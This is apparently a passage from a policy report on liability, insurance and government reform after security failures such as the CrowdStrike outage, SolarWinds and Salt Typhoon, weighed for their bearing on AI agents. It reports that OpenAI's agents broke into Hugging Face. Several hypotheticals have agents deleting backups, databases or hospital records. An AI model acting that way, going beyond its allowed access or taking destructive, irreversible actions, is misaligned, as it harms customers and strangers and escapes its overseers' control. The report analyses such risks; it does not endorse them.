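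Stranded passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, have done worse. According to CrowdStrike's announcement at the time, a federal court dismissed their suit in June 2025 because a law on airline deregulation blocks such claims, even against an airline's supplier. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026. The passengers then asked all of the court's judges to reconsider, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026). CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, and lost in January 2026.

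Customers' own insurers have paid some of the cost. United Airlines' cyber policies pay only after the airline has absorbed the first $50 million, according to *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026). The insurer Homesite is disputing its $5 million share, partly because it believes third parties have already compensated United. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that seven other insurers paid.

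CrowdStrike nonetheless changed its update process within weeks. It added the missing check on the number of inputs and corrected its checking program. It began releasing new settings in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and let customers delay them. It also hired outside reviewers to examine Falcon's code. Microsoft started work on letting security products run outside the core of Windows, where a similar fault would do less harm. No law compelled these changes, so they count as self-correction, but the companies learned what to fix from the large failure itself.

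### How large a penalty would have to be

A precaution pays for itself if

reduction in the chance of failure × penalty > cost of the precaution

Suppose a company worth $10 billion can cut its yearly chance of a serious breach from 5% to 3%. The table shows how much that reduction is worth to shareholders under each estimate, if the fall in the share price after a breach is permanent.

| Study | Fall in share price | Loss per breach | Most worth spending each year |
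|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson, Smith and Watson | 0.3% | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Acquisti, Friedman and Telang | 0.6% | $60 million | $1.2 million |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 1% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan | 2.1% | $210 million | $4.2 million |
| Amir, Levi and Livne, withheld attacks | 3.6% | $360 million | $7.2 million |
| Campbell and colleagues, confidential data | 5.5% | $550 million | $11 million |

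The lower estimates come from larger and more recent samples. Losses that small would justify hiring a few more security engineers, but not rebuilding the company's systems, as Equifax did after a breach that cost it about a tenth of its value. Two or three cases are too few to establish how large a loss must be to prompt such changes, but the losses that visibly changed a company were more than ten times the typical loss.

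The same calculation gives a more awkward result for CrowdStrike. Suppose that better testing and staged releases would have cut the yearly chance of a worldwide outage from 3% to 1%. These precautions would have been worth up to about $4 million a year to the company with a penalty of $196 million, and up to $108 million with a penalty equal to the $5.4 billion in damage. The actual penalty gave the company far too little incentive to take expensive precautions. But trying an update on a few computers before sending it to millions surely costs less than $4 million a year, so the existing penalty should have been enough to justify that.

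The temporary fall in the share price was a much bigger threat. If CrowdStrike's managers had expected to lose $30 billion, precautions costing hundreds of millions a year would have made sense. They apparently thought such an outage too unlikely to plan for, and a penalty can't deter people from taking a risk they don't see. Managers elsewhere have since watched the shares recover, and may reasonably conclude that the lasting penalty is smaller than it first looked.

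They had also had a warning in April 2010, when the security company McAfee sent out an update that mistook a vital part of Windows XP for a virus and disabled computers in hospitals, schools and businesses around the world. McAfee had not tested the update on the affected version of Windows with its newest product, and it promised to test more thoroughly. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, later co-founded CrowdStrike and was running it in July 2024.

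## Natural experiments in who pays for a security failure

CrowdStrike paid for only a small part of the damage from its outage, because contracts and the law left most of the cost with other companies. To find out whether vendors take more care when they have to pay for more of the damage, researchers can compare places with different rules, or the same place before and after a rule changes. Economists call these comparisons natural experiments because nobody set the rules to study their effects.

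### Cash machines and payment cards

When a customer denied making a cash withdrawal, a US bank had to prove that she was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in these three countries grew careless, until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. US banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

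A bank that has to refund 10,000 fraudulent withdrawals of $200 a year loses $2 million, so it has a good reason to find out how the thieves are doing it. If it can reject 95% of the complaints, it loses only $100,000 and may not bother. Customers who complained could even be prosecuted. In 1994, a British court convicted a policeman, John Munden, of attempted fraud after he disputed several withdrawals from his account. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later.

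A comparison of four countries is weak evidence, though. Their banks, criminals and cash machines differed in many ways besides the burden of proof, and Anderson gives no figures for fraud or spending. He had also helped Munden's defence as an expert witness, so he was not a neutral observer. But errors in counting fraud probably hid some of the difference between the countries. A British bank that rejected a genuine complaint presumably did not record it as fraud, while an American bank might have refunded a dishonest customer and counted the refund as a fraud loss.

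The introduction of chip cards in the US allows a before-and-after comparison. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually paid when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. After that date, whichever of the bank and the shop had not yet adopted chips paid. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud on cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, but fraud on cards used remotely, such as online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

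These figures can't separate the effect of the liability rule from the effect of the chip, which is hard to copy whoever pays for fraud. The rule probably helped mainly by leading shops to buy chip readers sooner. Some of the benefit then disappeared as criminals moved online. Accidents don't move elsewhere in response to better security, as criminals do, so a similar improvement in AI agents might last longer.

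The change in card liability also counts as self-correction, because card networks such as Visa and Mastercard imposed it by contract and no law required it. But the networks had contracts, directly or through banks, with nearly everyone who could prevent the fraud. No company has a comparable position between the vendors of AI agents and the strangers an agent might harm.

### Laws that make companies report breaches

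A law can also raise the cost of a breach by making companies notify the people whose data they lost. A company then has to pay for letters and call centres, and may face lawsuits and bad publicity. California's law took effect in 2003, and 44 other states had followed by the end of 2009. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different starting dates to measure the laws' effect.

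The researchers counted the identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, in each state and half-year from 2002 to 2009. They couldn't rely on counts of breaches, because companies reported more of them once the law required it. They then compared changes in states that had just adopted such a law with changes elsewhere. If identity theft rose by 10% in states without a law and by 4% in a state that had just adopted one, they would attribute the difference of six percentage points to the law. They also adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related laws on credit reports.

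In the working version of the study, the laws reduced reported identity theft by 5.7% on average (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). In the published version by Romanosky and colleagues, the reduction is 6.1%. Stricter laws, such as those that let victims sue, had no detectable extra effect.

The comparison would be misleading if states had passed laws because identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner, and bills took anywhere from about two months to two and a half years to take effect after being introduced. The laws may also have made people more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the benefit. The result held up when the researchers adjusted for newspaper coverage of the subject.

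The size of the effect is harder to believe. The Federal Trade Commission's reports don't separate thefts that began with a breach from those that began with, say, a stolen wallet, so the 5.7% is a share of all reported identity theft. Surveys suggested that between 12% and 35% of cases began with information held by businesses. If the laws affected only those cases, they must have prevented between a sixth and nearly half of them. That seems a lot, given that in one survey 44% of identity theft victims who had received a notification letter had ignored it. When the researchers measured identity theft per head of population instead of in percentage terms, the estimated reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

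The study also can't show whether companies took more care. Identity theft could have fallen because companies protected data better, or because people who received a letter closed their accounts before a thief could use them. Only the first explanation would be evidence that shifting the loss to companies makes them fix the causes.

The penalties were modest in any case. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million after a breach disclosed in 2007 that involved more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later, its quarterly profit was 47% higher. A later article, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, objects that scholars have treated all breach notification laws as doing the same thing. The laws differ in who can enforce them, and some also require reports to regulators.

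A duty to report accidents involving AI agents might do more good than a duty to report data breaches. A company that learns an agent has deleted another customer's backups can revoke its own agent's access the same day, whereas there is little a person can do after learning that a thief has her Social Security number.

### How software vendors avoid liability

Software vendors have several ways to avoid paying for the harm their products do. The simplest is a licence that limits their liability. Microsoft's licence for Visual Studio Code, a free program for writing software, lets a user recover "only direct damages up to U.S. $5.00" and nothing for lost profits or other indirect losses. Vendors of paid software often cap damages at what the customer paid over some period, such as a year.

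AI companies have copied these terms. The OpenAI terms of use that took effect in December 2024 limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded indirect losses, including lost data. A small shop paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. If an agent deleted the shop's order records and the shop lost $50,000, OpenAI would owe less than 0.5% of the loss, and possibly nothing.

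Banks that offer agents have similar terms. JPMorgan's customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). An American bank may therefore have to refund money a thief withdraws, but it need not refund losses from its own agent's bad decisions.

A licence binds only the people who accept it, but people who never accepted it face other obstacles to suing. Courts in the US and many other countries generally don't let people sue for negligence over a purely economic loss, meaning a loss of money without injury or property damage. If a careless ship's captain hits a bridge and the city closes it for a month, the bridge's owner can sue for the repairs, but a café on the far side usually can't sue for its lost customers. Courts fear that there would otherwise be no limit to the number of people who could sue.

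The same rule protects companies that lose data or crash computers. After the TJX breach, banks that had issued the stolen cards sued TJX for their costs. A US appeals court rejected their negligence claim because the loss was purely economic, though it let some other claims proceed. If an agent wiped a payment system's records, shops that couldn't take payments for a week would be in roughly the café's position.

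Claimants also have to prove what caused their loss. A victim of identity theft may have had the same data stolen from several companies, and in one survey 56% of victims didn't know how the thief got it. Causation should often be easier to prove when an AI agent is involved, because a log can show that the agent ran the command that deleted the files. Proving that the vendor did something wrong is harder. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many legal scholars think it will usually be infeasible to prove that a company was negligent or its AI system defective, because nobody can see how the system reached its decision. Many of them therefore favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Geistfeld considers the usual argument for strict liability one-sided because it omits some consequences of expanding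 liability.

Liability disclaimers can be fair. A large customer can negotiate a higher liability limit and pay for it, and a vendor that had to cover every loss would charge more or refuse risky customers. The customer may also be able to prevent the loss most cheaply, for example by keeping a backup. But these arguments don't apply to third parties, who never agreed to the disclaimer, and they are weak for small customers, who have to accept the vendor's terms.

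### Insurance between the vendor and the loss

Even a fully liable vendor may not bear the loss from a security failure, because it can buy insurance. Suppose a firm expects security failures to cost it $200,000 a year, and could halve that loss by spending $50,000 a year on better security. Without insurance, the firm would buy the security and come out $50,000 a year ahead. If fully insured, it would do so only if the insurer lowered its annual premium by more than $50,000. If the premium depends only on the firm's size, better security wouldn't lower it, and the firm would gain nothing from the spending.

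Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurance did little to reward companies for better security. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to make the market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers for taking them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers. The market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry.

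Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons for this:

- Insurers had little data, because companies didn't report many incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
- Thorough inspections were expensive and required expertise that most insurers lacked. They relied on questionnaires, which could establish that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) but not that it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts.
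- One flaw in Windows or a large cloud service could hit many customers at once, so insurers limited how much cover they sold and excluded some catastrophes.

They expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. Companies have few reasons to publicise their AI failures, AI systems are even harder to inspect than ordinary networks, and many businesses depend on the same few models. They acknowledge that accidental harm from AI should in theory be easier to predict than an attack, but think the technology changes too fast for past losses to be much of a guide. They conclude that only rules imposed in advance, such as mandatory tests and incident reports, are likely to change companies' behaviour much.

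Their evidence is the history of one market. It doesn't compare similar companies with and without insurance, so it can't show how secure the insured companies would otherwise have been. Some writers read the same history differently. Tech Policy Press's *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) goes further, saying that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. But it also says the cyber insurance market never developed the means of verification that insurers needed to control risk rather than only price it.

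These accounts can be reconciled, because an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks multi-factor authentication without being able to judge the rest of its security. Insurers therefore seem to have spread a few precautions that were easy to check, while doing little about the others. With AI agents, they could require backups that the agent can't delete, or a person's approval before any irreversible action. An insurer wouldn't need to understand the model to require either precaution. Both would reduce the risk of the accidents at issue here, though insurers would have to make sure that customers kept to them.

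CSIS also gives older examples of insurers improving safety. In 1896, fire insurance underwriters founded the body that now writes many American fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced car design for decades. Fires and car crashes are frequent and their causes change slowly, so insurers have plenty of data. Insurers would also get plenty of data from AI agents' everyday mistakes, but not from rare catastrophes.

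Optimists about AI insurance mostly predict that it will grow. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect it to follow the path of cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the US. Growth would help victims get paid but wouldn't by itself make agents safer. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI points to start-ups that help insurers price AI risk. Even its writer, who works for one of these start-ups, leaves open whether outside checks on AI systems will turn into box-ticking.

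### Insurers exclude AI

In 2026 many American insurers moved in the opposite direction. A standard exclusion that became available in January removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use it or an equivalent, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 such exclusions in force across 49 states. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to press reports cited by CSIS.

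These exclusions matter less for deleted files than for physical harm, because standard general liability policies had already excluded most lost data for about two decades. Companies can also buy special AI cover. Munich Re, for example, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself and insures the tool's performance. Schwarcz and Wolff say most cyber insurers avoided this kind of inspection. But CSIS reports that these products pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover.

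CSIS worries that companies will use less AI if they can't insure it. But losing insurance could help self-correction, because an uninsured company bears its own losses and so has more reason to choose a careful agent and restrict what the agent can do. This works only for losses the company could survive. A company worth $100 million loses the same amount whether its agent does $100 million or $10 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional damage. Insurance doesn't solve this problem either if insurers exclude catastrophes.

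Insurance also gives companies little reason to avoid harming others unless the law makes them pay for that harm, because a company that isn't liable has no need to insure against it. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* against the idea that insurance could replace liability.

### The European Union's new liability law

The European Union will soon shift some of these losses to software makers by law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires the maker of a defective product to compensate the people it harms, even if the maker was not careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) confirms that the directive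 covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a major update could bring an older agent under it.

The directive removes several defences that vendors have relied on. They can't exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract, and national laws can't cap it. A warning alone doesn't make a dangerous product acceptable. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer.

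Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the vendor to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those requirements could include some in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Together, these rules move the burden of proof some way towards the American rule for cash machines.

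However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals. It counts the destruction of data as damage in itself, unless anyone used the data even partly for professional purposes.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Sends a wrong setting to a medical device and injures a patient | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
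| Deletes photographs that the family can restore free from a backup | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| Deletes a freelance designer's folder of private and client files | Not for the files she used for work |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Books the wrong flight, so that a customer loses the fare | No, because the loss is purely economic |

The collapse of a payment system would therefore fall almost entirely outside the directive, unless it also injured people or damaged their property. Victims could still sue under other national laws, but they would face the older obstacles. The directive also lets a vendor escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available, though member states can remove this defence for certain products. A vendor might use the defence for a rare failure that no available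 test could have revealed.

The new rules will create another natural experiment, because they protect private data but not business data. If liability makes vendors more careful, consumer agents sold in Europe should improve faster than agents sold to businesses. The comparison would be imperfect, since vendors often use the same model for both, and businesses can demand better terms.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims, including companies, to prove that an AI provider's fault had harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that Europe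 already had enough regulation. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

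## Histories of government reform after major cyber incidents

If customers, investors and courts don't make vendors fix their products, voters might do so through the government. A damaging failure embarrasses officials, who can respond with new rules. Repairs required by law would not count as self-correction, but they could protect people just as well. American officials have promised reforms in response to five famous incidents since 2015, and some of those reforms are old enough to judge.

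### The stolen personnel records

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the US government, announced that intruders had broken into its systems. They had taken records on about 22 million people, including background checks that listed applicants' debts, drug use and foreign relatives. The intruders got in with a contractor's login details, and OPM had been slow to require a second proof of identity.

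The Office of Personnel Management's inspector general had reported serious weaknesses every year since 2007, and in November 2014 suggested shutting down some systems. A 2004 presidential directive had also called for federal employees to log in with smart cards.

After the 2015 theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the White House gave agencies 30 days to fix their most urgent security problems. Within weeks, the share of users at civilian agencies who logged in with a smart card or an equally strong method rose from 42% to 72%, so agencies evidently could have made this change sooner. That December, Congress gave agencies a year to encrypt sensitive data and adopt multi-factor authentication. Agencies that missed the deadline faced no fine, though OPM's director had resigned and the government later paid $63 million to settle victims' lawsuits.

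Those duties are still law, but in 2021 another president had to order agencies to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption within 180 days. By then, the government had issued much the same order three times in 17 years.

The same 2015 legislation protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about attacks, but did not require them to share anything. Congress had debated such protection for years before the theft. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily. In November 2026, infrastructure operators were asking for another ten years of protection, according to Geller (2026), *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

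### SolarWinds and the signed promise

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers tampered with an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The intruders then chose roughly a hundred companies and nine federal agencies to spy on.

The attack showed that a customer could follow good security practice, including installing updates promptly, and still let an intruder in. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 therefore shifted some of the work of securing software to vendors. Any company selling software to a federal agency would have to sign a form attesting that it followed certain secure practices, such as protecting the computers on which it built its products. A vendor that lied risked prosecution for making a false statement. One that couldn't sign had to give the agency a plan for adopting the missing practices or risk losing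 the sale.

The first deadline for signed software security forms was in June 2024. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). The government had already dropped a plan to write the requirement into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Including it in those rules would have made it harder to remove.

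Agencies may still ask for the software attestation form if their own risk assessment supports it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for vendors because each agency can now set its own terms (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

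Not all vendors wanted the change. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, did not find the form especially burdensome. His main objection in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* is that it covered only some of the practices the government recommends. He adds that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the full list. The form could therefore have made a difference only at vendors without such a programme, for whom the burden was presumably greater. Nobody appears to have measured whether software improved during the 19 months.

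### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They had got in through an old account protected only by a password. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, while drivers queued for petrol and thousands of stations ran out.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until the attack. It issued its first binding pipeline directive 20 days later, using emergency powers that let it skip the usual public consultation. The directive required operators of about a hundred critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours and name a contact available at all times. A second directive, in July, required specific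 defences and a recovery plan. Fines reportedly started at about $7,000 a day.

Operators complained that the second directive was too rigid and didn't suit the machinery that runs a pipeline. In 2022, TSA extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours and let each operator propose how it would meet goals such as separating business computers from those that control the flow of fuel. TSA has renewed the directives several times, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules that would also cover railways.

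The directives are the best example here of a quick reform that lasted. They are also relevant to accidents, because an operator that separates its networks and practises recovery is better prepared for both a criminal and a reckless AI agent. But TSA issued them only after a large failure. US officials had warned pipeline operators in 2012 about a campaign of intrusions, which they later attributed to Chinese state hackers, and had responded with advice.

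### The reporting law that nobody yet has to obey

No general federal law required SolarWinds or Colonial Pipeline to tell the government when they were attacked. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces a 2022 reporting law to concerns after these two incidents. The law will require companies in critical sectors, such as energy, banking and health care, to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The government estimates that it could cover more than 300,000 organisations.

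The penalty for failing to report an incident is indirect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which will receive the reports, can ask a company for information, then subpoena it, and then refer the case to the Justice Department, which can take the company to court.

These duties begin only when CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline set by Congress, then expected to finish in May 2026, and later changed that to September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

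Part of the delay comes from commenters' objections to the draft CIRCIA rule, which many wanted to cover fewer companies and match the reporting rules they already follow. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has promised that the final version will fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). This is sensible, since a bank dealing with an intruder shouldn't have to spend the first day filling in four forms. But more than four years after the law passed, CISA still lacks the information Congress wanted it to have.

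Even when the law takes effect, it may not cover accidents caused by AI agents. It defines an incident as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority". If an agent deletes a hospital's records using a password the hospital gave it, the deletion may not count as an incident.

### Microsoft's cloud and the board that investigated it

In May and June 2023, Chinese spies read email belonging to more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, which let them forge the credentials that Microsoft's email service accepts. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed records of who opened its mailboxes.

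The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the intrusion. Biden's 2021 order had created the board, with members from government and industry, on the model of the agency that investigates American plane crashes. In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the spies had obtained the key.

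The board made 25 recommendations but could not compel anyone to follow them or to give evidence. Microsoft expanded an internal security programme and gave more customers detailed records at no extra charge, but no binding duty on cloud providers followed.

The board had other weaknesses. The order required it to begin with SolarWinds, but it examined a different flaw and never reported on SolarWinds. Some of its members worked for companies that compete with those it might investigate. The Trump administration dismissed all the members in January 2025. By then the board had published three reports and was investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies. The cybersecurity professor Toby Murray called the dismissals "a risky move" in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*.

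*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties proposed a successor to the defunct board in November 2026, and that lawmakers also want safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government. If the successor could demand evidence, it could trace an agent's accident to its cause, which could help meet one of the conditions for self-correction.

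### Salt Typhoon

A Chinese hacking group that US officials call Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight American communications companies. The public learned of the intrusions in September 2024. The hackers recorded whom people called and listened to some conversations, including those of presidential candidates. They also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

The Federal Communications Commission regulates American telephone companies. Its *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) acknowledges that the attackers used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses.

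In January 2025, five days before the change of president, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already obliged carriers to keep intruders out of their networks. A carrier was unlikely to meet this duty unless it changed default passwords, used multi-factor authentication and patched known flaws. The FCC also proposed requiring a much wider group of companies to write and follow security plans.

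After industry groups objected, the FCC's new majority reversed the ten-month-old ruling by two votes to one in November 2025. The majority argued that the 1994 law concerns wiretaps in one part of a network and gives the FCC no authority over the security of the rest. It added that the FCC could not have enforced the duty without first writing detailed regulations, which would mean the ruling never had a usable penalty.

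The majority also thought cooperation was working better than compulsion. Carriers had told the FCC that they were patching faster, restricting access and looking harder for intruders. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), which three industry groups issued, argued that carriers need the freedom to respond quickly to complex threats.

Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against the repeal, replied that the attack itself had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such weaknesses. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, pointed out that the FCC had set no milestones for judging whether cooperation was succeeding. She had proposed rewriting the rules after public consultation, which would have answered the complaint about procedure. Her point about milestones is hard to dismiss, because the evidence that security improved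 comes from the carriers themselves.

GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a July decision by Congress's auditor, concluded that the repeal was itself a rule. The FCC should therefore have submitted the repeal to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it, but the FCC had not done so.

Congress has instead considered a voluntary approach. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, describes a bill that would give a working group 18 months to write best practices. Carriers could choose whether to follow them and whether to have an outside assessor certify the result. Unless the working group can stop carriers from shopping for a lenient assessor, this could recreate the problem Anderson found in vendor-paid certification. The bill passed a Senate committee on 18 November 2026,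 but Democrats, who take over the committee in January, boycotted the meeting. Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*, considers the bill's fate uncertain.

### The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

By contrast, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, applies to almost anything with software in it that a company sells in the EU, whoever buys it. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs among the products covered. The Act exempts some products that have their own safety rules, such as cars and medical devices.

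From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer will have to:

- assess a product's security risks and design it to reduce them
- release it without any known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and with secure settings switched on
- keep a list of the software components inside it
- provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people will normally use the product for less time

Manufacturers can check most products themselves, but some more sensitive ones, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment. Authorities can order a company to withdraw a product that doesn't meet the requirements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

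For a company with CrowdStrike's current revenue, the 2.5% maximum is roughly $160 million, less than the 2024 outage has already cost it. But an authority can impose the fine before anything goes wrong, so a manager who thinks an accident is unlikely still has a reason to prevent it.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a single website. The Act's article on fines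 takes effect only in December 2027, so the reporting duty appears to carry no fines under the Act for its first 15 months.

The Commission has added detail since the Act passed. In December 2025, for example, it specified when a national team may delay sharing a report with other countries. The main timetable has held so far. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), written in September, still gave December 2027 as the date for full application.

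The Act would cover only some failures of AI agents. Heaton (2026), in *The EU clock that starts on Friday*, explains that it applies to products, not hosted services, so an agent that a customer installs is probably covered, while one that runs entirely on a website may not be. Brombach notes that an exploited vulnerability by definition requires a malicious actor. A severe incident does not clearly require one, so regulators or courts will have to decide whether a manufacturer must report an agent that wiped a customer's records by mistake.

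### How long the duties took and how long they lasted

The table shows the delay in each case from an official or widely publicised warning about a similar weakness to the first binding duty. The choice of warning is a matter of judgement. For SolarWinds, the table counts from the 2017 NotPetya attack, which spread through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software. For Salt Typhoon, it counts from the 2006 disclosure that spies had used a Greek telephone network's wiretapping functions to listen to the prime minister. For the reporting law, it counts from a bill on critical infrastructure security that failed in the Senate in 2012, and for the EU, from the 2016 attack that used hijacked webcams.

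| Incident or law | Duty, and who had it | Penalty | Latest status | Years from warning to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records, 2015 | Federal agencies: encrypt data, use multi-factor authentication | None | Kept, but repeated by order in 2021 | 8 (2007–2015) |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Vendors selling to agencies: attest to secure practices | Prosecution for false statements, lost sales | Optional since January 2026 | 7 (2017–2024) |
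| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Critical pipeline operators: report incidents, separate networks, plan recovery | Daily fines | Loosened in 2022, then renewed | 9 (2012–2021) |
| Reporting law, 2022 | Companies in critical sectors: report within 72 hours | Subpoena, then court | Final rule awaiting approval in November 2026 | 14 so far (from 2012) |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | No binding duty | None | Review board dismissed in January 2025 | No duty yet |
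| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Telephone carriers: secure their networks | Disputed | Repealed in November 2025 | 19 (2006–2025) |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers: report now, secure products from December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | In force in stages | 10 (2016–2026) |

When governments did impose a binding duty, they took between 7 and 19 years to do so. Most of these delays would be longer if counted from an earlier starting point. For example, Congress's auditor put federal information security on its list of high-risk problems in 1997.

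### Decay or slow accumulation

Reforms that follow major cyber incidents may decay once the public loses interest. The signed promises lasted 19 months, the telephone ruling ten months and the review board less than three years. CISA has also lost around 1,000 staff, according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*. Officials quoted by Starks worry that public apathy about Salt Typhoon has weakened support for telephone security rules. Most people can't tell whether a spy has their call records, so few complain.

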